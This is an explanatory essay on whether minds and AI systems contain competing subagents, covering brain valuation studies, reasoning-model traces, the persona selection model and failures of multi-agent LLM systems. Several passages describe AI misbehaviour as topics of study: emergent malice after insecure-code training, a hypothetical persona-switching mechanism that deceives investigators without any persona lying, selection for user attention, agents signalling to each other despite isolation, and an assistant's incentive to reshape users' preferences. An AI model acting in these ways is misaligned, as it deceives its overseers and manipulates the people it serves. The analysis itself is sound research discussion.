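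Patience may still depend on areas outside this valuation system. *The right temporoparietal junction enables delay of gratification* used magnetic stimulation to alter activity in that region, which is near the back of the brain. It concludes that the region helps people wait by focusing their minds on their own future, and that it works partly by changing value signals in the striatum. If this is right, one part of the brain makes a person more patient by changing a valuation that the whole brain shares, rather than by acting as a patient subagent that outbids an impatient one.

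McClure's 2004 paper also cites a finding that heroin addicts discount delayed money as well as delayed heroin more steeply just before treatment, when they crave the drug, than just after it. A subagent that wanted only heroin would have no obvious reason to make them impatient for money, unless they meant to spend it on heroin. The craving seems to change how they value delayed rewards in general.

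A single valuation signal does not rule out subagents. Russell and Zimdars's arbitrator adds up its subagents' values, so someone who recorded only the total would find one signal. An fMRI scan also averages over many neurons, so it could miss two intermingled groups that valued the options differently. But the evidence for a single signal does count against the division that McClure's group proposed, which is the clearest attempt so far to match two conflicting subagents to two sets of brain areas.

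### Choice spread across the brain

McClure's group, and Kable and Glimcher, looked for brain areas that represent value. Hunt and Hayden (2017), in *A distributed, hierarchical and recurrent framework for reward-based choice*, argue that many areas repeat similar computations and that a choice emerges from all of them together. They question the assumption that separate areas value the options, compare them, and then select an action.

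One proposed mechanism is mutual inhibition. Suppose two groups of neurons receive inputs of 10 and 9 for two options, and each group's activity equals its input minus 0.9 times the other's activity. The first group settles at 10 and the second at 0, so a small difference in input produces a clear choice without an arbitrator comparing the options.

Hunt and Hayden also suggest that some signals of value are by-products of this process. If the inhibition is weaker, at 0.5, the two groups settle at about 7.3 and 5.3, and their total is 12.7, two-thirds of the combined input. Total activity would therefore rise whenever the options became more valuable, and a scanner might detect this even if no part of the brain calculated or used the total. If so, a correlation with value is weak evidence that an area's function is to represent value. This applies equally to the 2004 and 2007 results.

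The framework is hierarchical in the limited sense that different parts of the cortex process information over different lengths of time, as the fast and slow layers of a robot do. This kind of hierarchy does not require the slow areas to control the fast ones.

Several findings support a distributed account. In one imaging experiment, people chose between options with several attributes. The model that best explained their behaviour had competition within each attribute, between attributes and between whole options. Activity in the striatum, parietal cortex and prefrontal cortex reflected these kinds of competition. In *Working memory and attention in choice*, people saw two options in turn. When the second appeared, activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the posterior parietal cortex reflected its value, as well as activity in the striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.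 These areas span both of the systems that McClure's group had treated as separate.

The value of the first option left only a weak trace, which fits a related theory that the brain evaluates one option at a time. These results do not prove that every area takes part in the choice, because one area could calculate the value and pass it to the others.

A brain can also spread a choice over many areas without containing subagents. In the mutual inhibition example, each group of neurons stands for an option and has no goal of its own. Competition between attributes is closer to a subagent model. If one group of neurons always favours the sooner reward and another the larger one, we could describe them as two subagents with different goals.

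It is hard to tell from behaviour whether people choose in this way. *Neural reward system reflects individual value comparison strategy in cost-benefit decisions* compared a model in which people weigh one attribute against another with one in which they calculate a single value for each option. The two models' estimates of how strongly a person preferred one option had an average correlation of 0.66 in choices about delay, so the models often made similar predictions.

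### Do reasoning models contain a society?

Researchers can read and alter a neural network's internal activity far more precisely than a brain's. Some recent language models also write a long reasoning trace before they answer. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that these traces work like a conversation between several perspectives that question and correct one another.

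They gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models derived from the same base models. Another language model looked for conversational behaviour in each trace. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often it found such behaviour in the reasoning models, after adjusting for trace length.

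| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a question and answering it | 34.5 | 45.9 |
| Shifting to another perspective | 21.3 | 37.8 |
| Reconciling conflicting views | 19.1 | 34.4 |

The judge also estimated how many perspectives each trace contained and described their personalities. In one task, DeepSeek-R1 had to rewrite a sentence about throwing hatred into a fire. The judge found seven perspectives in its trace, including one that proposed new wordings and another that objected when those wordings added ideas missing from the original sentence. It found only one perspective in the ordinary model's attempt.

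To check the judge, Kim and colleagues gave it 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated closely with the true numbers (0.86). It attributed 82 per cent of the words correctly when there were two speakers and 69 per cent when there were four. Every debate had at least two speakers, so the test does not measure how often the judge would find several voices in text by one person arguing with himself.

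The strongest evidence comes from an intervention. Kim and colleagues studied a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into thousands of separate features. They chose a feature that is active on words like "Oh!", mostly in conversation, and strengthened or weakened it while the model played a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

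| Feature | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Weakened | 23.8% |
| Unchanged | 27.1% |
| Strengthened | 54.8% |

Strengthening the feature also produced more questions, more changes of perspective and more checking of results. Strengthening a randomly chosen conversational feature had a much smaller effect, raising accuracy by about 4 percentage points more than strengthening a randomly chosen non-conversational one.

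This shows that a marker of surprise can improve reasoning, but a single reasoner would probably also improve by stopping more often to think "wait, is that right?" In the researchers' statistical model, about a fifth of the improvement came through habits such as checking results and setting subgoals, which need only one perspective. Weakening the feature made conversation rarer but lowered the model's success rate by only 3.3 percentage points, so most of its original success did not depend on the feature. A closer test for subagents would suppress one perspective, such as the critic, and see whether its objections disappeared while the other perspectives carried on as before.

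Training experiments gave further support. Kim and colleagues trained a small model on the same game, rewarding correct answers and the right format but not conversation. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 per cent, and the model increasingly asked itself questions and expressed conflicting views. Partway through training, the judge identified two distinct characters, who referred to themselves as "we".

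The researchers also taught some models to reason in dialogues and others to reason in monologues, using the same problems, and then rewarded them for correct answers. After 40 steps, the models taught with dialogues answered about 38 per cent correctly and those taught with monologues 28 per cent. With a different small model, the scores after 150 steps were 40 and 18 per cent. Dialogue seems to help a model learn, but it may not be essential in the long run. A model without this initial teaching eventually caught up with the one taught with dialogues, though it became more conversational along the way.

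*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that reasoning models are generally no better than ordinary ones at tracking what different people believe, although a model that contains several perspectives might be expected to do this well. DeepSeek-R1 did much better on one set of tasks when the researchers removed the multiple-choice options, so the format may explain part of the weakness. The results suggest that the benefits of reasoning do not reliably extend to such tasks, but the researchers did not test whether the reasoning traces contain distinct perspectives.

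It is also doubtful that these perspectives have different goals. Most seem to want the right answer and to disagree about how to find it, like Minsky's See and Move, which both help build the same tower. The two voices in the rewriting task come closer to having conflicting goals, since one wants novelty and the other fidelity. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether a trace is a discussion within a simulated group or one mind simulating such a discussion.

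### Characters and the network that plays them

The characters that a language model can portray are more obviously agent-like. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published by the AI company Anthropic, sets out a theory of how such characters shape an AI assistant's behaviour. A language model first learns to predict text of all kinds. To predict what a character in a story will do next, it has to represent that character's beliefs and goals, so it learns to simulate many characters, or personas. Developers then train it on conversations between users and an assistant. According to the theory, this training mainly refines one persona, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that persona.

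The theory explains some odd results of training. When researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, the models began to express a desire to harm people. Someone who secretly inserts security flaws is more likely to be malicious, so the training makes a malicious Assistant more probable. If the user asks for insecure code, writing it is not a sign of malice, and a model trained on such examples does not become malicious in general.

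Marks and colleagues also describe evidence from inside a network. Wang and colleagues found a feature in GPT-4o that strongly controls this kind of misbehaviour. Strengthening the feature made the misbehaviour worse, and weakening it reduced the misbehaviour. The same feature is active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. Lee and colleagues' analysis of Luigi and Waluigi left open whether a trained network contains anything that corresponds to a persona. At least one type of character seems to have its own representation, and changing that representation changes what the model does.

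Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence may be skewed, because features that a model learned from human text may be easier to interpret than those it learned later. One study found that fewer than 1 per cent of features were specific to the later stage of training, and nobody yet knows how important those features are.

The personas are not necessarily subagents of the assistant, and the ability to play a villain does not show that a villain is competing for control. The foraging animal's three subagents are all active at once and all affect what the animal does, whereas in the persona selection model one persona mostly replaces the others, as an actor plays one part at a time.

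Marks and colleagues leave open whether any agency lies outside the Assistant. At one extreme, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant only when this serves them. At the other, the network runs personas without sharing their goals, much as an operating system runs programs, so all the agency belongs to the personas. Between these extremes, training might produce a simple mechanism that chooses which persona to use. If developers rewarded a model for holding users' attention, for example, this mechanism could learn to pick whichever persona held it best. The system as a whole would then pursue attention, even if none of its personas wanted it.

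This kind of mechanism could also deceive people without any persona telling a lie. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to answer as Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when someone mentions those Olympics. Bob honestly doesn't know and Alice isn't asked, so an investigator who looked only for dishonest personas would find none.

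One experiment gives tentative evidence that a model can have preferences even when it isn't writing as the Assistant. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of a user's message, which said that the user would give Claude Sonnet 4.5 a probability problem if a coin landed heads and ask for help poisoning a city's water supply if it landed tails. The model then completed the message, writing "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions of the test, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task the Assistant preferred. Before the second stage of training, the same model typically gave each outcome a probability of about one half.

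This counts against the view that the trained model only predicts text, since the outcome of a coin flip doesn't depend on which task comes next. But the network might have acquired the preference, or the Assistant's traits might have spread to everything the network writes, or the network might have learned to predict stories in which things go well for the Assistant. Other evidence counts against hidden goals. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual conversational format, it treated the request as part of a computer file and completed the file. They conclude that such observations do little to decide between the views, and expect that much larger amounts of later training could make the persona selection model less accurate.

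### Are the parts agents at all?

In a discussion of Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency*, one reader objected that a group of agents is a very poor model of a human mind. The reader accepted that the mind has parts with different abilities and tendencies, but denied that these parts are much like agents, and said that the multi-agent model is far more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. The reader also expected it to be a poor model of the first AI systems with general human-level abilities, if developers build them by adding components such as memory to a language model.

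Kulveit had argued in the same exchange that we can reasonably model such a system as a composite, much as we can model a human mind. He also separates which agents contain which from which level is more powerful. For example, a university's Tea Appreciation Society is a composite agent made up of students, but it has much less agency than any of them. A theory of composite agents therefore has to allow for strong agents at one level and weak ones at another.

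This helps against anyone who assumes that a subagent must be a complete person in miniature. It does not fully answer the objection, because a society's members are more clearly agents than the society is, whereas the reader doubts that the parts of a clear agent, such as a person, have goals at all. The ventral striatum, for example, does not clearly meet Bennett's condition for having wants, since its activity seems to follow the values of the whole person. The objection is weaker for some minds than for others. There is more reason to speak of a subagent in an ex-smoker whose craving keeps leading them to new ways of getting a cigarette than in a person calmly choosing between $20 now and $40 next month.

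Ngo hopes that researchers can use a mathematical theory of subagents to work out what to look for inside neural networks. He compares this to earlier research that searched for a network's beliefs by looking for patterns that probability theory predicts. One reader expected today's networks to be too messy to contain clean subagents. Another replied that if capable systems tend towards such a structure, researchers should already be able to detect some sign of it in current language models.

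## What follows for systems built from interacting components?

Engineers who build a system out of several AI agents know what its parts are. That isn't enough to predict how the whole system will behave, because it can lack properties that all of its parts have, such as consistency.

### Consistent parts, inconsistent whole

Suppose the foraging animal should go into the open only if food is there and no predator is near. Three subagents judge the situation, and the animal adopts the majority's answer to each question.

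| | There is food (p) | There is no predator (q) | Both are true (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subagent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Subagent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Subagent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each subagent is consistent, but the animal as a whole believes that there is food, that there is no predator, and that the two are not both true. The first two beliefs lead it to go out, while the third leads it to stay in.

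*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2004) illustrates this problem, called the discursive dilemma, with a court case. Two of three judges find that there was a valid contract, and two find that the defendant did something that would breach it. Only one judge finds both, so a majority holds that the defendant is not liable. The dilemma resembles the Condorcet paradox but concerns beliefs instead of preferences.

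Other voting rules don't solve the problem. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule can always produce a consistent and complete set of answers while meeting three conditions:

- The rule works for every combination of consistent individual answers.
- It gives every member equal weight.
- Its verdict on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

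"Complete" means that, for each proposition, the group accepts either it or its opposite. The example shows why the conditions clash. The second and third conditions together imply that only the number of supporters matters. Two subagents accept p, two accept q, and two accept "not both", so the group must accept all three or reject all three. It can't consistently accept all three, because they contradict one another. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept "not p", "not q" and "p and q", which also contradict one another.

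List and Pettit trace the failure to lost information. The same totals could have come from two subagents who accept p and accept q but deny "p and q", and a third who denies p and denies q but accepts "p and q". A rule that uses only the totals cannot distinguish these inconsistent subagents from the consistent ones in the table, so it is unsurprising that the rule can't guarantee a consistent result.

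Each way to restore consistency gives up one of the requirements. The animal could obey a single subagent. It could leave a question open unless all three agree, as Wentworth's committee leaves options unranked. It could also rank the questions, voting separately on p and on q and then inferring the rest. It would then go out, although two of its three subagents think it should stay in. If it voted on "p and q" first, it would stay in. Ranking therefore restores consistency, but whoever chooses the ranking may also choose the action. The same choice arises in designing a program that polls several language models on each step of an argument.

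### Groups with and without a leader

Experiments with language models have compared ranked and unranked groups directly. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of group.

| Kind of group | How its agents work together |
|---|---|
| Independent | Each works alone, and a program joins their answers without comparing them |
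| Decentralised | They debate in rounds and settle on a joint answer |
| Centralised | An orchestrator divides the task, checks the results and combines them |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator directs them, but they can also message one another |

The centralised group is a hierarchy in the sense of lines of command, and the decentralised group is the corresponding heterarchy. All the agents in a group work on the same task, so the study provides little evidence about conflicting goals. The agents are closer to Minsky's See and Move than to the foraging animal's subagents.

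The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. Two gaps where a model was no longer available left 260 combinations of model, task and organisation. Every combination used the same prompts and tools. A group used roughly the same total amount of computation as a single agent, so each member had less. The table shows the single agent's average success on five of the tasks, followed by the relative change for each kind of group.

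| Task | Single agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +75% | +81% |
| Searching websites | 32% | −35% | +9% | 0% |
| Office work | 63% | −11% | +6% | −1% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% | −5% | −3% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −42% | −50% |

In financial analysis, one agent could read the news while another read company filings and a third studied operations, and an orchestrator combined their findings. Crafting could not be usefully divided in this way. A single agent made a stone wall in three steps, by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting. A centralised group assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, although finding the recipe took one step and every agent could already see the inventory. This pattern fits Simon's account of hierarchy, in which division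 helps if each part can finish its work without depending much on the others.

The losses of 39 to 70 per cent all come from Minecraft crafting tasks, so they may not extend to other kinds of work. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research*, a 2026 paper on AI systems for science, nonetheless cites them as a finding about complex sequential reasoning, which it says makes up most deep scientific research.

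Groups with a leader and groups that debated had similar success rates on average. Kim, Gu and colleagues report 47.7 per cent for decentralised groups, 46.3 for centralised ones and 46.6 for single agents. Hybrid groups did least badly at crafting and nearly as well as the others at finance, but they needed 44 turns per task, compared with 26 or 28 for the simpler groups and 7 for a single agent. Across all the groups and tasks, adding agents changed performance by an average of −0.3 per cent.

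Groups with a leader did not need it to be their most capable member. In a further test on website searches, groups with strong workers and a weak orchestrator did better than groups with weak workers and a strong orchestrator, for all three companies' models. With Anthropic's models, strong workers succeeded 42 per cent of the time under a weak orchestrator and 32 per cent under a strong one.

### How errors spread

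The study gives independent groups an error amplification of 17.2, compared with 7.8 for decentralised groups and 4.4 for centralised ones. These figures estimate, from the text the agents produce, how much extra work their coordination failures create. They are not ratios of failure rates. By the paper's averages, an independent group fails 63 per cent of the time and a single agent 53 per cent, so the group fails 1.2 times as often. In an analysis that accounted for other features of coordination, error amplification had no significant effect on success.

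Checking reduced omissions. Single agents left out something they had already established in 16 to 25 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent for groups with an orchestrator, 11 per cent for groups that debated and 24 per cent for independent groups. But communication also caused errors, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, in 2 per cent of cases in centralised groups, 3 per cent in decentralised groups and 12 per cent in hybrid groups. The independent groups are a weak test of working separately, because the program that combined their answers was not allowed to take a vote or look for contradictions.

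### Will better models change the comparison?

Kim, Gu and colleagues find that groups of agents tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. This is partly arithmetic, because a group can almost triple a success rate of 35 per cent but can raise a rate of 90 per cent by only a ninth. The threshold also fitted 15 of 16 combinations of model and task in two task sets added to the study later, though each set had only 20 tasks.

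The paper calls this its most robust result, but its statistics support a weaker claim. The effect of the single agent's success rate passes the strictest test and is positive, meaning that groups do better on tasks where single agents do better. The term that measures whether extra agents help less on those tasks does not pass. The measures of coordination also add little to the paper's predictions. A simple model that uses only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36.0 per cent of the variation in cases not used to fit it, while the full model, with 20 terms, explains 37.3 per cent. The full model is more useful for choosing between kinds of organisation, since it identified the best one in 87 per cent of the cases not used to fit it.

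The strongest models in the main experiments, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. Newer models succeed more often alone, so if the threshold holds, groups should help on fewer of these tasks today, though harder tasks may replace them. The researchers also tested their predictions on newer models searching websites, and the predictions for groups were off by about 6 percentage points on average. That is encouraging for website search but doesn't show whether the predictions hold for the other five kinds of task.

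### A list of failures

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied what goes wrong inside groups of agents, which success rates don't show. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, they examined records of what agents wrote and did in seven popular frameworks for building such groups. They identified 14 kinds of failure from 150 of these records and published a dataset of more than 1,600.

The list has three categories. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) uses the list to study other systems and describes what each category covers. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the share of failures in each category, using an earlier version of the list based on about 200 records.

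| Category | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Design | An agent departs from its role, or the system has no rule for when to stop | 42% |
| Misalignment between agents | An agent ignores another's message or drifts away from the task | 37% |
| Verification | Nobody checks the result, or the check is wrong | 21% |

"Misalignment" here means a breakdown in coordination. The agents may all have the same goal and still fail in this way.

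Cemri and colleagues conclude that better models will not be enough. In a passage that *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes, they compare such systems to organisations of sophisticated people that fail because their structure is flawed. Later work suggests that the choice of model also matters. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the list to agents that diagnose faults and found that, of three models, Gemini 3 Flash had consistently fewer failures and made more accurate diagnoses. The two findings are compatible because a model can reduce failures without removing those caused by the structure.

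Ranked and unranked structures seem to fail in different ways. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives examples from agents that estimate probabilities. In a group of agents that criticised one another's forecasts, pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. In a pipeline, where each agent passes its work to the next, later agents did not check whether earlier ones had found any real evidence, and the final forecast was confident but poorly supported. A third group, which aimed at consensus, drifted towards the midpoint of its members' views. These are single cases, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

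The list of 14 failures also omits many types of failure. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures from research papers and from reports posted on GitHub, and sorted them into 65 types. About two-thirds of the failures from each source belonged to types with no counterpart among the 14. All 14 had a counterpart among the 65, although the shorter list distinguishes more finely between coordination failures.

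Agents that work for different people can fail in further ways. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that each have their own principal, the person or organisation they act for, and keep private information. Some familiar failures disappear. For example, these agents can't lose a shared conversation history because they don't have one. Other failures change their meaning, because the same act can serve one principal and fail another. For instance, an agent negotiating with a seller serves its principal by withholding the most its principal would pay.

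Agents can be harder to keep separate than expected, because those in a shared environment can signal to each other indirectly, as termites do. In August 2026, the research organisation METR reported on agents that had communicated despite a set-up meant to isolate them.

### Can rigid parts make an adaptable whole?

The orchestrators in these experiments direct other agents, but those agents also limit what an orchestrator can do. Michael Timothy Bennett proves a theorem about this kind of limit in *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?* (2024). (He is not the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, whose condition for wants appeared earlier.) He models a system as a stack of layers, such as cells, organs and organisms, or hardware and software.

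Each layer has a finite vocabulary of facts that it can make true. A statement is any set of these facts that can be true together. A policy is a statement the layer commits to. Its completions are the policy itself and every statement that adds facts to it. Bennett calls the number of completions the policy's weakness. A weak policy commits the layer to little and leaves it many options.

Suppose the bottom layer of a robot can raise the left arm, raise the right arm and switch on a lamp, in any combination. If its policy requires only that the lamp is on, it has four completions: the lamp alone, the lamp with the left arm, the lamp with the right arm, and the lamp with both arms. These four completions become the vocabulary of the layer above, which can combine them into at most 2⁴, or 16, statements.

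| What the bottom layer commits to | Weakness | Most statements the next layer can make |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 256 |
| Lamp on | 4 | 16 |
| Lamp on and left arm raised | 2 | 4 |
| All three | 1 | 2 |

Bennett measures the adaptability of the upper layer by its utility, ε. This is the weakness of the weakest policy that performs its task correctly, minus the number of correct outputs, |O|. (It is a different quantity from the utility of an expected-utility maximiser.) The theorem, which he calls the Law of the Stack, states that

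ε + |O| ≤ 2ʷ,

where w is the weakness of the policy one layer down. The proof follows the example. The left-hand side is the number of completions of some policy in the upper layer, which can't be more than the number of statements that layer can make. With a vocabulary of n facts, a layer can make at most 2ⁿ statements, and n is at most w because the vocabulary comes from the completions below.

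The theorem assumes that each vocabulary is finite, that the upper layer's vocabulary comes entirely from what the lower policy leaves open, and that every layer below the top has at least one policy that meets its own task. Adaptability is also a count of options, so an option the system will never need counts as much as one that could save it.

Bennett concludes that living things adapt more efficiently than present AI systems because they delegate adaptation to their parts. Cells and organs adjust to their own circumstances, while a computer's hardware stays fixed as the software above it learns. The theorem alone does not establish this, because it requires the lower layer to leave enough options open, and a layer can do so without changing. For example, a computer chip's instruction set is fixed but permits an enormous variety of programs.

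The limit is also very loose. If the lower policy has only 20 completions, the limit for the next layer is already above a million. Bennett writes that greater utility in one layer requires a weaker policy below, but this follows only if the layer has already reached its limit. His other reasons for delegation are informal, as he acknowledges. One is that a swarm of drones fails if it depends on a leader that breaks down, but can carry on if the drones coordinate with their neighbours.

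Bennett's account of how a whole breaks up is easier to apply. Suppose one cell can survive by policy A or B and another by B or C. They can form a collective that follows B. If an outside constraint stops the first cell from using B, each cell can still survive, but they no longer share a policy. Bennett compares this, only as an analogy, to cancer, in which cells stop serving the body and pursue their own survival. His account gives designers a reason to impose the weakest constraints that still produce the behaviour they want. A manager that controls its subagents too closely may leave them with no policy that serves both their own goals and the whole's.

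### Whose goals count?

A coherent agent may still have subagents with different goals. Anyone who tries to serve that agent, such as the designer of an AI assistant, must then decide which goals to count. A weighted sum of the subagents' utilities counts all of them, but some desires seem to deserve no weight, such as a person's wish for revenge that almost every other part of them rejects.

A pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, moridinamael (2021), in *Mental subagent implications for AI Safety*, proposes a way to identify such desires. The AI takes each subagent in turn and asks how every other subagent would feel if this one got what it wanted. It adds up the answers, perhaps weighted by how much suffering is involved, and ignores subagents with very low totals. In symbols, the score of subagent i is

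sᵢ = Σⱼ eᵢⱼ, for all j other than i,

where eᵢⱼ is how much better or worse subagent j fares when i is satisfied.

We can test this on a person with two unpopular desires. One is the ex-smoker's craving. The other is her conscience, which wants her to report fraud at the company where she works. Suppose that these two don't affect each other, and that her other three subagents react as follows:

| Subagent satisfied | Approval | Comfort | Health | Total |
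|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craving | −1 | +1 | −3 | −3 |
| Conscience | −2 | −1 | 0 | −3 |

The two totals are the same, so an AI that ignores the craving must ignore her conscience as well. The score measures how inconvenient a goal is for the others, but an inconvenient goal can still be worth pursuing. moridinamael worries that the AI might discard sex, ambition or competitiveness because they cause so much trouble for the rest of the person.

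The score also leaves out how much a subagent suffers from being ignored, and like any sum over subagents, it depends on how many we count. It is also unclear whether a rejected subagent's view of the others still counts. If the AI had already decided to ignore Approval and no longer counted its view, the total for her conscience would rise to −1.

Scoring a subagent as a whole also hides the difference between ways of satisfying it. A nicotine patch might relieve the craving without harming her health, and an anonymous report might satisfy her conscience without upsetting anyone she knows. An AI that had excluded both subagents would have no reason to suggest either option, even though each would benefit one part of her without harming the others. It would do better to score outcomes, as a weighted sum does. Her conscience could still be outweighed, but only when the other subagents had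 more at stake. The drawback is that her wish for revenge would also be counted.

moridinamael also suggests a simpler test, which is that people genuinely want something if they claim to want it beforehand and would still claim afterwards that they had wanted it. This excludes many impulses that people regret. But it would approve of Kulveit's cult, provided that the recruit was eager to join, because membership makes people endorse their membership.

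### Serving someone who disagrees with themselves

Kulveit's Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, based at Charles University in Prague, treats this as a general problem for AI alignment. Many proposals for making an AI serve a person assume that the person has consistent preferences at any given time. The group uses the term "self-unaligned" for a person who lacks such preferences. In the group's simple model, a person consists of parts that want different things, a picture of the world that the parts share, and a procedure, such as voting, that combines what they want. An AI's designer needs a function that takes all of this and produces an AI aligned with the person.

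"Aligned with the person" can then mean several incompatible things. Suppose the ex-smoker asks her assistant to order a packet of cigarettes. If the assistant follows whatever her parts have settled on for now, it places the order. If it follows the rule she made for herself last week, it refuses. If it tries to give each part some of what it wants, it might offer a nicotine patch. The group observes that alignment proposals often rely on one of these meanings implicitly, and that the choice of meaning can greatly affect the result.

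An assistant may also find it easier to change the person than to serve her as she is. It can't satisfy all her parts while they disagree, but weakening either her craving or her resolve would end the conflict. The group thinks that for some definitions of alignment, even an AI that seemed successfully aligned would have a reason to make people more consistent, and that this pressure on people could be dangerous.

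moridinamael is more willing to let an AI intervene. In that proposal, the AI would gently guide people towards insights that resolve their inner conflicts, and would do something like therapy on the parts that cause the most suffering. It would not simply remove every part that fails to survive the truth, since people might lose their sense of meaning that way. A good therapist already does some of this. The difference is that a therapist's work doesn't become easier in every other respect once the patient wants fewer things, whereas an assistant's might.

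Kulveit's group expects alignment problems to interact. For example, an AI that is good at modelling and persuading people could affect politics even if it serves its developers faithfully. One reader of the group's announcement thought the group had its priorities wrong. The reader considered getting a powerful AI to do what its developers intend so much harder and more dangerous than the other alignment problems that they have little in common with it.

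Another reader argued that the AI may be self-unaligned as well. Suppose a network has three layers, and training rewards it for solving mathematical problems, helping people and manipulating them. If each layer learned from only one of these rewards, the layers would develop different values, and the network's behaviour would be a compromise between them. The reader accepts that real training is never this tidy. But if trained networks do contain a mixture of values, an AI might share many of a person's values without matching them exactly, and it would have to resolve its own conflicts as well as the person's.
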